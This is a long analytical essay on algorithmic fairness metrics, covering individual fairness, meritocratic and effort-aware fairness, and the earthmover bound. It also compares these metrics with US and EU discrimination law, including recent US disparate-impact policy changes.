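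Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example in which the rule works as intended. A college uses a program that assigns each applicant a probability of admission. Two applicants have similar grades and test scores and went to the same school, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The college considers wealth irrelevant, so its similarity metric puts them only 0.01 apart. The program gives the wealthier applicant 0.9 and the other 0.7, perhaps because it learned from past decisions that favoured wealth. The 0.2 gap is twenty times what the Lipschitz condition allows.

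This verdict depends on the judgment that wealth shouldn't count. A college that disagreed could put the two applicants 0.2 apart, and the same scores would then pass. Fleisher also compares two universities that take race into account. One uses a program that learned from past admissions to prefer white applicants. This preference helps the program predict success, because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores, because the test may be biased and these applicants have less access to test preparation. It treats a black applicant with 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can write down a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. Objecting to only one of them requires a moral judgment about when race may count.

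*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) uses two extreme metrics to show how much the choice of metric matters. If the distance between any two people is 0, a bank must give everyone the same chance of a loan. If the distance between any two different people is 1, and the bank's records are detailed enough to identify each person, for instance by fingerprints or DNA, then every lending rule passes, because two chances of a loan can never differ by more than 1.

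### Fleisher's other objections

The need for prior moral judgments is one of four objections that Fleisher raises against individual fairness as a definition of fairness.

Fleisher also argues that similar treatment isn't enough for fairness. In one example, Universal Rejection, a program advises a college to turn down every applicant. In another, High Risk, the designers of a program that predicts reoffending start with an individually fair version and then raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount for no reason. Similar people still receive similar treatment, but Fleisher thinks they could all rightly complain of unfairness. Fleisher rejects the reply that these decisions are wrong without being unfair, on the grounds that nobody would feel the need to correct a rejected student who called her treatment unfair.

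The examples are persuasive, but they don't apply only to individual fairness. A college that rejects everyone, as in Universal Rejection, also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, since its admission rates are zero in every group. The example therefore counts against any definition that only compares people or groups with each other.

Fleisher also doubts a popular plan to learn the similarity metric from human judges. Researchers hope that if enough people judge how alike pairs of applicants are, their mistakes will cancel out. Averaging removes random mistakes but leaves any that the judges share. If every judge underrates members of group B by 0.1, the average of a thousand judges' ratings will still be 0.1 too low.

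The remaining objection is that some values have no common measure. A college must choose between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee might reasonably still be undecided, even though it prefers Claire with 1320 to Claire with 1300.

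Suppose the metric measures each applicant's distance from an ideal student, and two applicants are equally distant when the committee can't decide between them. Then Bridget is as far from the ideal as Claire was with 1300, and also as far as Claire is with 1320. But the better score must have brought Claire closer. No three distances can meet all these conditions, so Fleisher concludes that no accurate metric exists for such decisions.

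The weak point is the assumption that if a college can't decide between two people, they must be equally far from the ideal. The Lipschitz condition limits how differently the college may treat them, but it doesn't require the college to prefer whoever is closer to the ideal. A metric could therefore put Bridget and Claire at slightly different distances from the ideal without determining which of them the college should choose.

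### Opening a gap between groups

Universal Rejection and High Risk don't necessarily disadvantage one group relative to another, so Räz doesn't count them as discrimination. But he proves that if the groups' scores are distributed differently, someone could alter an individually fair model to hurt one group in particular and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

The proof works because the condition sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment. Any change to the scores therefore preserves individual fairness if it moves no two people's scores further apart. One such change is a *local contraction*, in which the manipulator picks a range of scores, moves everyone in that range down to the bottom of it, and lowers all higher scores by the width of the range. In the invented example below, the scores are people's chances of a loan and the range is 0.5 to 0.6.

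| | Scores before | Lending rate before | Scores after | Lending rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 | 56% | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 52% |
| Group B | 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 56% | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 48% |

Group B loses more because three of its members fall in the range, but only one of A's does. Each group has one member above the range, so the losses there are equal. No two applicants' scores are further apart than before, so if the old scores were individually fair, the new ones are too.

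Räz's other device, a *folding map*, reverses the order of people within the range. Someone who had 0.6 falls to 0.4, while someone who had 0.5 stays at 0.5, so the better applicant now has a lower chance. In the example, folding produces a gap of eight percentage points between the groups instead of four.

Such changes don't require bad intentions. Räz notes that sorting scores into a few risk bands may produce a contraction. Manipulation has limits, however, because targeting B also lowers the scores of some people in A. If the two groups have very similar scores, a manipulator can't hurt one without hurting the other about as much.

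Räz concludes that demographic parity is a separate requirement that must be enforced alongside individual fairness. In the example, the lending rates became unequal while individual fairness still held. This would be odd if the individual metric were a technique for making group outcomes similar.

### Moving the rule from individuals to groups

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that nobody has a principled way to choose the similarity metric. If a machine learning program finds the features that best predict repayment, and similarity is measured by those, someone still has to check whether that program is fair, and checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another similarity metric. Equally accurate programs may also rely on different features and so produce different metrics. Dwork and colleagues had suggested letting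 people help choose the metric used for them. Eva objects that an optimistic member of a minority might choose one that ignores racial bias, and that their choice wouldn't make a biased program fair.

Eva's alternative applies the same idea to groups. *Base rate tracking* requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Among the two hundred borrowers, the average score in A must be exactly 30 points higher than in B. Half of this requirement has the form of the Lipschitz condition:

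D(A, B) ≤ d(A, B).

Here d is the difference in base rates and D is the difference in average scores, so the average scores may not differ more than the base rates do. Under the other half, they may not differ less. Eva thinks both halves are equally well motivated. If women reoffend much less often than men, he considers it plainly unfair to predict similar rates for both.

Eva turns the principle behind individual fairness into a group metric that forbids equal average scores whenever base rates differ. This metric conflicts with demographic parity, whereas we would expect it to resemble demographic parity if individual fairness were about similar outcomes.

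Eva also compares the two criteria on six kinds of discrimination that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent. In four, the decision maker treats a group worse, either openly or by using a stand-in such as neighbourhood. Base rate tracking detects these about as well as the Lipschitz condition, provided the groups' base rates are similar. It has more trouble with the other two, in which a lender deliberately picks bad borrowers from a minority to give it a poor record, or rejects one well-qualified member of the majority to deflect complaints. These are harder to detect because swapping the scores of a good and a bad borrower within a group doesn't change the group's average.

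Eva replies that other group metrics, such as equal error rates, will often detect the problem. This is true if many good and bad borrowers change places. But swapping two equally good borrowers changes no group metric. The earlier case, in which a bank refuses one of two nearly identical applicants on a whim, is an example.

Eva is right that groups are easier to compare than individuals, because a group has a repayment rate while a single person either repays or doesn't. But the claim that two groups are alike if their base rates are alike is a moral judgment, which people may reject if past discrimination caused a difference in base rates. Eva leaves that question aside. Base rate tracking has content because Eva specifies what makes groups similar, and one can also specify what makes individuals similar.

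### Where the standard comes from

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* names sources for the similarity metric, and only one of them, the proposal that group metrics should "fill the void", leads back to similar group outcomes. Poe and El Mestari attribute that proposal to Fleisher.

Fleisher instead recommends using group and individual metrics together. He writes that the group metrics have counterexamples of their own and that none of them seems sufficient alone. They can reveal biases that show up only in the aggregate and that a learned similarity metric may have picked up unnoticed. This makes them useful for checking the similarity metric, but not as a source for it. He thinks moral judgment about which differences between people may fairly count should fill the gap. Poe and El Mestari rightly cite him for the claim that consistency isn't sufficient for fairness, but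 he doesn't support their step from there to group similarity.

The better test is to look at the standards that researchers have actually supplied.

#### Merit

*Meritocratic fairness*, the rule from *Fairness in Learning* against favouring a worse applicant over a better one, has a simple formula. If f(x) is the quality of applicant x, such as her expected repayment, then for any two applicants

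P(x is chosen) > P(y is chosen) only if f(x) > f(y).

Here the program learns while it makes decisions. A bank that starts with no records, for example, finds out whether people repay only by lending to them. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after one-armed bandits, the slot machines that a gambler can learn about only by playing. An ordinary learning program would soon start to favour whoever looks best so far, and might be wrong. A meritocratically fair program has to treat two applicants equally until it is confident that one is better. *Fairness in Learning* proves that, for one class of problems, the program's loss compared with always making the best choice can be exponentially larger in the worst case than it would be without the fairness requirement.

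The original set-up assumed one applicant from each group in every round. A follow-up paper, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), drops this assumption and lets a company hire any number of people from a large mixed pool. It notes that meritocratic fairness can be defined without mentioning groups, and that a program can satisfy the strictest version without data on who belongs to which group. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) classes meritocratic fairness as an individual notion and describes later variants. One covers decisions with lasting effects and forbids favouring an action that is worse in the long run, and another reintroduces groups.

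Meritocratic fairness is hard to reconcile with the single-conception thesis. Suppose the bank knows which of the two hundred borrowers would repay. The formula then requires the same chance of a loan, p, for all who would repay, and the same chance, q, for all who would default, with p at least as high as q. Equal lending rates would require

0.6p + 0.4q = 0.3p + 0.7q,

which is true only if p = q. The bank can therefore satisfy both requirements only by giving all two hundred people the same chance. If it lends to exactly the people who would repay, it satisfies meritocratic fairness with lending rates of 60% and 30%.

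The formula contains no distance and refers directly to the applicants' quality, so the reply that the merit lies in the distance, not in the metric, doesn't work here. Meritocratic fairness also counts against Poe and El Mestari's suggestion that nobody needed to invent a metric for merit because an accurate model already satisfies it. The metric was needed because a program that is still learning isn't accurate yet.

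Fleisher objects that oppression has shaped who has merit, so a method that rewards merit is likely to reproduce the biases that fair machine learning is supposed to reduce. This is a serious objection to merit as a standard of fairness, but it also shows that the standard has content, because nobody could object to an empty rule in this way.

#### Effort

Two people can have identical CVs although one of them had to work much harder for hers. In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) want the similarity metric to take this into account. They model effort on force in physics, which equals mass times acceleration. Mass becomes the disadvantage that holds a person back, such as childhood poverty, and acceleration becomes the change in something relevant to the decision, such as her income. They calculate the acceleration from running totals. Someone who earns $60,000, $90,000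 and $100,000 in three successive years has running totals of $60,000, $150,000 and $250,000. These grow by $90,000 and then by $100,000, so the acceleration is $10,000. It would be negative if it were calculated from the annual figures, and she would appear to have stopped trying.

Write E for a person's effort and S for the total of the relevant feature, here income over all the years. The distance between two people is

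d(x, y) = √(α(E(x) − E(y))² + (1 − α)(S(x) − S(y))²).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much effort counts. Suppose two borrowers have the same total income but efforts of 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With α = 0 they count as identical, and the bank has to give them the same chance of a loan. With α = 0.25 they are 0.3 apart, and their chances may differ by up to 30 percentage points. The Lipschitz condition only limits the size of the difference, so the bank doesn't have to reward the harder worker and could even favour the other borrower.

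Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people care about such changes over time. The 149 participants, all US residents with a bachelor's degree, saw pairs of real records covering several years of either arrests or household income. They rated how much the two records differed in trend, in total and overall, and gave each person the risk score they considered fair. The table shows how strongly the trend and total ratings correlated with the other judgments.

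| | Arrests: trend | Arrests: total | Income: trend | Income: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with overall difference | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with difference in fair risk scores | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The trend mattered more than the total in every comparison. However, the experiment didn't test whether people also want to adjust for disadvantage. A trend is also an imperfect sign of effort. One participant pointed out that income could fall because of retirement or job loss.

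Nguyen and colleagues also propose a group version, which requires equal rates of favourable predictions among people from different groups who have made the same effort. If one group has made more effort on average, its overall rate can be higher. The same concern for effort therefore appears in both individual and group fairness, as Binns would expect, and it does not require similar overall outcomes in either.

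### When individual fairness leads to equal rates

Dwork and colleagues worked out exactly how far individual fairness can depart from demographic parity. The answer depends on the *earthmover distance* between the two groups, another name for the Wasserstein distance. If each group is a pile of earth, it is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other:

d_EM(A, B) = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y).

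Here h(x, y) is the share of the earth moved from x to y, d is the similarity metric, and the minimum is over all ways of turning one pile into the other.

Suppose the metric puts people who would repay at a distance of 1 from people who would default, and puts any two people with the same outcome at a distance of 0. In group A, 60% would repay, and in group B, 30%. To turn B's distribution into A's, we have to move 30% of it a distance of 1, so the earthmover distance is 0.3.

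By the theorem, if the metric puts no two people more than 1 apart, the largest gap in lending rates that an individually fair procedure can have equals the earthmover distance. Here that gap is 30 percentage points, and a bank that lends to exactly the people who would repay reaches it. If the metric put good and bad borrowers only 0.5 apart, the earthmover distance would be 0.15 and the largest gap would be 15 points. A bank would reach that gap if, for example, it lent to everyone who would repay and gave everyone else a 50% chance of a loan.

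This is why individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only for groups that are close under the chosen metric. When the earthmover distance between groups is large, their outcome rates can differ but don't have to, since a lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies both individual fairness and demographic parity. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, overstate the conflict when they infer that the two kinds of fairness cannot both hold if the groups' features are very different.

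#### Fair affirmative action

A lender may want to show its better offer to two groups at equal rates even when the groups are far apart. In the earlier example from Dwork and colleagues, 90 of the 100 people in the minority and 90 of the 900 in the majority have low credit scores. Suppose that people within a cluster are practically identical and that the two clusters are a distance of 1 apart. The earthmover distance between the groups is then 0.8, and the lender could show its better offer to 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority. To equalize these rates and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people, it would have to give everyone the same chance of seeing the better offer, regardless of credit score.

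Dwork and colleagues' solution, which they call *fair affirmative action*, is the procedure mentioned earlier that relaxes the condition between groups. It has two steps:

1. Assign each member of the minority a lottery over members of the majority. Similar people must get similar lotteries, the lotteries together must cover the majority evenly, and the average distance between people and their matches should be as small as possible.
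2. Find the best individually fair procedure for the majority alone, counting the lender's losses on the minority through these matches. Then treat each member of the minority like a person drawn from her lottery.

In the example, the ten high scorers in the minority are matched with high scorers in the majority. Each of the minority's 90 low scorers has a one-in-nine chance of being matched with a low scorer and an eight-in-nine chance with a high scorer. If the lender shows its better offer to every high scorer in the majority and none of its low scorers, then on average 80 of the minority's low scorers and all ten of its high scorers will see it too, so the rate is 90% in both groups.

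Individual fairness then fails between the groups. A low scorer in the majority has no chance of seeing the better offer, while a low scorer in the minority has an 89% chance, although the metric treats them as practically identical. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest violation involving each member of the minority, averaged over the minority, can't exceed the average distance between people and their matches, which is 0.8 in this example.

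They give two reasons for relaxing the condition between groups. Relaxing it fits the idea of preferential treatment, and information about how people compare may be less reliable across groups than within one. Somebody could accept the second reason without wanting similar outcomes for their own sake.

As an alternative, Dwork and colleagues also mention replacing the metric d with the closest metric under which the groups have a small earthmover distance. They connect this with the view that the original metric misses potential that people couldn't develop because they had less access to resources. Binns's adjusted test scores serve a similar purpose, but his college adjusts only for the points it decides applicants lost to adversity. The new metric must bring the groups close together regardless of how much potential went undeveloped. Here someone does choose the similarity metric to get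 similar group outcomes, so Poe and El Mestari's account of individual fairness fits this case well.

#### A test on census data

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment from Zhou's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton. It used Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Zhou used sex or race as the sensitive attribute and included five other attributes, such as age and education. Zhou then repaired the data with a disparate impact remover, as Poe and El Mestari did.

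The further apart the two groups' attributes were in earthmover distance, the more individual fairness fell after the repair. It was also more likely to fall when the groups differed in their averages than when they differed in spread. This makes sense because closing a gap between averages means moving most of a group in the same direction, away from people in the other group who had the same attributes.

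The result fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly. Dwork and colleagues start with individual fairness and ask how unequal the groups can be, while Zhou forced the groups toward equality and measured the effect on individual fairness. Wu and colleagues report the direction of the effects but not their size. They also describe individual fairness as agreement between a person's result and those of the people nearest to her in non-sensitive attributes. By that standard, any correction for group membership tends to look unfair to individuals, so the result might be quite different under a metric that adjusts for disadvantage.

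### Conception, constraint or tool

The Lipschitz condition on its own is best described as a constraint. Once someone has chosen a metric that is neither of Räz's extremes, the condition rules out some decisions, such as arbitrarily refusing a loan to one of two nearly identical borrowers. It can also rule out sharp cut-offs. Fleisher mentions legal scholarship that criticises the maxim of treating like cases alike because it would forbid a minimum driving age, which separates people born a day apart. People can disagree about whether that is a fault, but a rule that forbids something is not entirely empty.

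The constraint and a similarity metric together express a conception of fairness, which varies with the metric. A lender that measures similarity by the chance of repayment and one that measures it by effort disagree about what people deserve. Poe and El Mestari would credit the metric with all the moral content. But demographic parity is also incomplete, since their definition refers to "a given sensitive attribute" and someone has to decide which attributes are sensitive. Equal lending rates for people born on odd and even dates would satisfy the same formula without expressing any view of fairness that people hold. Individual fairness leaves far more open than demographic parity does, but the difference is one of degree.

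Fleisher calls individual fairness a tool, as do Poe and El Mestari. Fleisher thinks it helps detect unfairness, because a clear violation is evidence that something is wrong, though passing the test proves little. Poe and El Mestari see it as a way to implement a conception of fairness that comes from elsewhere. Both descriptions fit the Lipschitz condition, which can serve merit, effort, correction for disadvantage or similar group outcomes, depending on the similarity metric. They don't fit meritocratic fairness, because its formula already contains its standard of fairness. Meritocratic fairness is therefore a second conception among the field's fairness metrics, even if one counts only what the formulas define.

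## Whether discrimination law keeps the ideas apart

Discrimination law separates two complaints that people often confuse when they discuss fair algorithms. A job applicant may complain that an employer treated her worse because of a protected characteristic (a "sensitive attribute" in computer science), which is called *disparate treatment* in the US and *direct discrimination* in the EU. Or she may complain that a rule the employer applied equally to everyone puts her group at a disadvantage, which can amount to *disparate impact* in the US and *indirect discrimination* in the EU. If these are separate wrongs, fairness metrics that resemble them might also express separate conceptions of fairness.

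### Treatment and effects

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against any individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Researchers can test for this by sending employers applications that differ only in a protected characteristic, so qualifications can't explain a difference in responses. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which black applicants heard back less often than otherwise identical white ones.

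The Supreme Court added disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the company still lost, because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well and both disadvantaged black applicants. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes three steps in a claim:

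1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose the two hundred people from the earlier example apply for jobs instead of loans, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B can do the work. An employer's test selects 50 of the capable people in A, 20 of those in B and nobody else. Group B's hiring rate is 40% of group A's, below the common 80% threshold, so the employer would have to justify the test. It probably could, since everyone it hires can do the job. But suppose another test costs no more and selects 45 capable people in A and 25 in B. Both tests make 20 wrong decisions, but the second has less impact on group B, so a rejected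 applicant could win by pointing to it. This argument wouldn't work against an employer whose test selected exactly the 60 and the 30, because narrowing the gap would mean making mistakes.

EU law uses a proportionality test. As Poe explains, a neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In both systems, unequal rates can start a case but don't decide it, so neither system requires demographic parity.

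### Where the metrics match the doctrines

Demographic parity and the disparate impact metric correspond to the first step of a disparate impact claim but leave out the justification that may follow. They also don't identify the cause of a gap, such as which of a model's features produced a difference in hiring rates. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. The Supreme Court held that they also had to identify the specific practice responsible for the disparity.

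The disparate impact metric, as Poe and El Mestari define it, protects only the underprivileged group. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that disparate impact law protects majorities and minorities equally, though it cites several legal scholars who disagree. If the Office is right, this metric is more one-sided than the law it comes from, and it is the metric that best supports the strong reading of the single-conception thesis.

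In disparate treatment law, "because of" usually means that the employer would have decided differently had the person belonged to another group. Counterfactual fairness uses a similar comparison, but also lets traits that group membership influences, such as income, change with the group. In the toy model from the first section, the bank's income requirement is therefore counterfactually unfair to a woman from B who earns 30, even though the bank would also have refused a member of A who earned 30. A lawyer would probably treat the requirement as a neutral rule with unequal effects and consider whether the bank could justify it. A causal metric that accepts income as a legitimate influence is closer to disparate treatment law. One that accepts no influence of group membership is closer to disparate impact law, but leaves no room for justification.

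Equalized odds and predictive parity have no close legal counterpart. Neither the three-step test nor the EU definition of indirect discrimination mentions error rates, though a worker might use unequal error rates as evidence that an employer's test measures the wrong thing.

Like the law on direct discrimination, individual fairness compares a person with someone similar, but it forbids more. A bank that lends to one of two nearly identical members of A and refuses the other on a whim violates the Lipschitz condition without discriminating on any protected ground. The Office of Legal Counsel describes Title VII as an exception to at-will employment, the American rule that employers can generally hire and fire as they like.

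### Poe's argument about hiring

In November 2023, Poe argued that many automated hiring systems probably break EU law because their developers have made them "fair". Poe discusses the thesis that fair machine learning mostly seeks similar group outcomes, and considers whether employers may lawfully pursue that goal.

Poe distinguishes three kinds of equality. Under *formal equality of opportunity*, employers judge applicants by appropriate qualifications and choose the best qualified. *Substantive equality of opportunity* adds an effort to give everyone the chance to gain those qualifications. *Equality of outcome* means similar results for groups even if their members' qualifications differ.

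EU directives start from equal treatment but let member states compensate for disadvantages. Poe calls mild measures, such as outreach programmes, positive action. Preferential treatment in the hiring decision itself is positive discrimination. Because such measures are exceptions to an individual right, the Court of Justice of the EU interprets the permission for them strictly. Poe relies on four of its cases:

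| Case | Measure | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Women automatically get priority over equally qualified men where women are under-represented | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same priority, unless something about an individual man tips the balance in his favour | Lawful if every candidate gets an objective assessment |
| *Badeck* (2000) | Reserved training places, and guaranteed interviews for qualified women | Lawful |
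| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex gets the post ahead of a better-qualified one | Unlawful |

Poe thinks that a system which removes group gaps regardless of base rates goes further than the rule in *Kalanke*, because it undervalues some people's qualifications and overvalues others' before anyone compares two applicants. Nobody can then establish whether the two are equally qualified, and a better-qualified applicant cannot override the preference.

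If an employer filled 90 posts equally from the two groups, as the bank did with its 90 loans, it would pass over 15 capable people in A for 15 people in B who can't do the job. The 15 people in A would have a stronger complaint than Mr Kalanke, who lost to an equally qualified colleague.

Poe acknowledges that these cases all concern sex and that scholars disagree about whether the Court would treat other characteristics the same way. A more serious problem is that Poe treats accuracy as the measure of an objective assessment, although the records may be biased, as Cooper and Abrams point out. If managers have underrated women for years, correcting a model trained on their ratings would make the assessment more objective, and it's hard to see why that should count as preferential treatment. Weerts and colleagues object for similar reasons to treating every fairness correction as positive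 action.

### Which methods the argument covers

Poe doesn't discuss causal or individual fairness, but extends the article's argument to separation and sufficiency by analogy with *Abrahamsson*. An employer that sets a minimum qualification and then equalizes outcomes among everyone who meets it would still be choosing partly by group.

This extension seems too broad. An employer with perfect forecasts satisfies equalized odds by hiring exactly the capable people in each group, which gives nobody preferential treatment. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training tends to produce calibration, so it often needs no correction. The argument is stronger against an employer with imperfect forecasts who reaches equalized odds by using different cut-offs or lotteries for different groups. In the US, Title VII has explicitly forbidden employers since 1991 from adjusting employment test scores,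 or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex.

So the argument applies to methods that adjust decisions by group, and all three families include such methods. One causal method has a bank subtract 10 from every income in group A, which treats two people with the same income differently because of their group. Another has the bank use only features that group membership doesn't influence, and the bank may then not need to know anyone's group. Under individual methods, a college might add 100 points to one group's test scores, which is an adjustment by group, or compare raw scores, which isn't. Meritocratic fairness, which forbids favouring a worse applicant over a better one, is close to what Poe calls formal equality of opportunity.

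Even a group gap can shrink without any such adjustment. If an employer drops a diploma requirement that is irrelevant to the job, it may hire more people from B while applying the same rule to everyone. Poe counts the voluntary removal of such criteria as positive action. But Poe also writes that a metric that eliminates gaps regardless of base rates gives one group preference, however developers implement it. This is plausible if the groups' relevant qualifications differ, but not if the gap came from an irrelevant requirement.

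### Why a fixed metric may not fit EU law

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell doubt that any metric can capture what EU law means by discrimination. The directives are deliberately general, so that courts can apply them in different countries and circumstances. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disparity must be to count as discrimination, and what evidence to admit. Their decisions depend partly on the kind of harm and on whether the disparity reflects a systemic injustice. Wachter and colleagues call this approach *contextual equality*.

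They consider this flexibility an advantage but see two problems with applying it to algorithms. A company could choose whichever metric makes its system look best. Victims may also never learn that they have a case, because a model gives none of the signs of prejudice that a person might.

They therefore propose a standard statistic, *conditional demographic disparity*, as a starting point for evidence. It measures the gap between groups among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In the earlier example, two university departments each admitted men and women at the same rate, so the disparity conditional on department is zero despite the university's overall gap. A judge must still decide whether department choice justifies the overall gap, just as a supporter of causal fairness must decide which influences to accept.

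This is also a difficulty for Poe. If the lawfulness of a disparity depends on context, the lawfulness of a correction may too, and it would then be too early to judge fair hiring systems in general. But the rulings on automatic preference set a fairly firm limit, and systems that simply equalize hiring rates are the most likely to exceed it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't prescribe a fairness metric either, but refers back to discrimination law. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. It requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate measures against them. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

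### Neutrality or preference

*Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles* (Keswani and Celis, 2024) starts from two principles in American legal thought. *Anti-classification* holds that decisions should not depend on protected characteristics. *Anti-subordination* holds that the law should break down social hierarchies, if necessary by taking those characteristics into account. The paper places demographic parity, equality of opportunity and causal independence under anti-classification, because all three are meant to make decisions or their results independent of group membership.

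Keswani and Celis think this neutrality does too little for marginalized groups. A bank that equalizes its lending rates may lend to members of a minority who then default, which lowers their credit scores. Keswani and Celis also cite their earlier work on people who try to improve their chances with a model, for example by raising their credit scores. This is often harder for members of a minority, and equal selection rates didn't remove the disadvantage. Selecting the minority at a higher rate than the majority could make it equally hard for both groups.

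Poe objects that fairness metrics give some groups preferential treatment, while Keswani and Celis object that many of the same metrics rule it out. Keswani and Celis don't address whether fairness methods are legal, so they aren't answering Poe directly. Their examples count against the strong reading of the single-conception thesis, since demographic parity forbids a higher rate for a disadvantaged group even where that would help it. However, they use "anti-classification" loosely, to cover both ignoring group membership and equalizing results, which discrimination law treats as distinct.

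### US policy since April 2025

The US government is trying to narrow the law on unequal effects. The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 asking federal agencies not to enforce disparate impact rules. The Justice Department says the order, number 14281, rejects the doctrine for creating "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when groups' outcomes differ. In December 2025 the department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money.

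On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the agency's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The office argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race. Its main example was *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, to avoid a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the department had no strong evidence that it would have been liable.

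The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that unequal effects should lead to liability only if they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and the Office presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks meet this standard. It also says that a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer who dropped an unnecessary diploma requirement to hire more people from B could then be breaking the law, although Poe would call this positive action.

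Other agencies have followed. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* report that the Education Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave up the doctrine that summer. By October, the EEOC had sent a plan to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An agenda described in the National Law Review projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

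These are changes in what federal agencies enforce. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. A company that drops its checks for unequal effects could therefore still be sued over those effects.

### Two wrongs and the single-conception thesis

The Office of Legal Counsel wants to treat unequal effects only as evidence of unequal treatment. Poe and El Mestari argue for the opposite reduction, in which even metrics that look like tests of unequal treatment serve the goal of similar outcomes. The case law fits neither view well. Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. New Haven was trying to avoid unequal effects and still lost.

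The law therefore recognizes at least two wrongs, and someone can object to unequal treatment without wanting similar outcomes. But this doesn't establish which conception of fairness the metrics express. A company may check its hiring rates only to avoid lawsuits, and a researcher may choose a causal metric because she hopes it will make the groups' rates more similar. The wrongs also don't correspond to the three families of metrics, since causal metrics can resemble either doctrine.

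Poe could accept all of this, because the article on hiring argues that algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination are different things. If fairness metrics serve a different goal from the law's, legal distinctions are no evidence against that goal. It would be stronger evidence if people who choose causal or individual metrics were content with unequal hiring rates once they knew that the employer had treated everyone alike.
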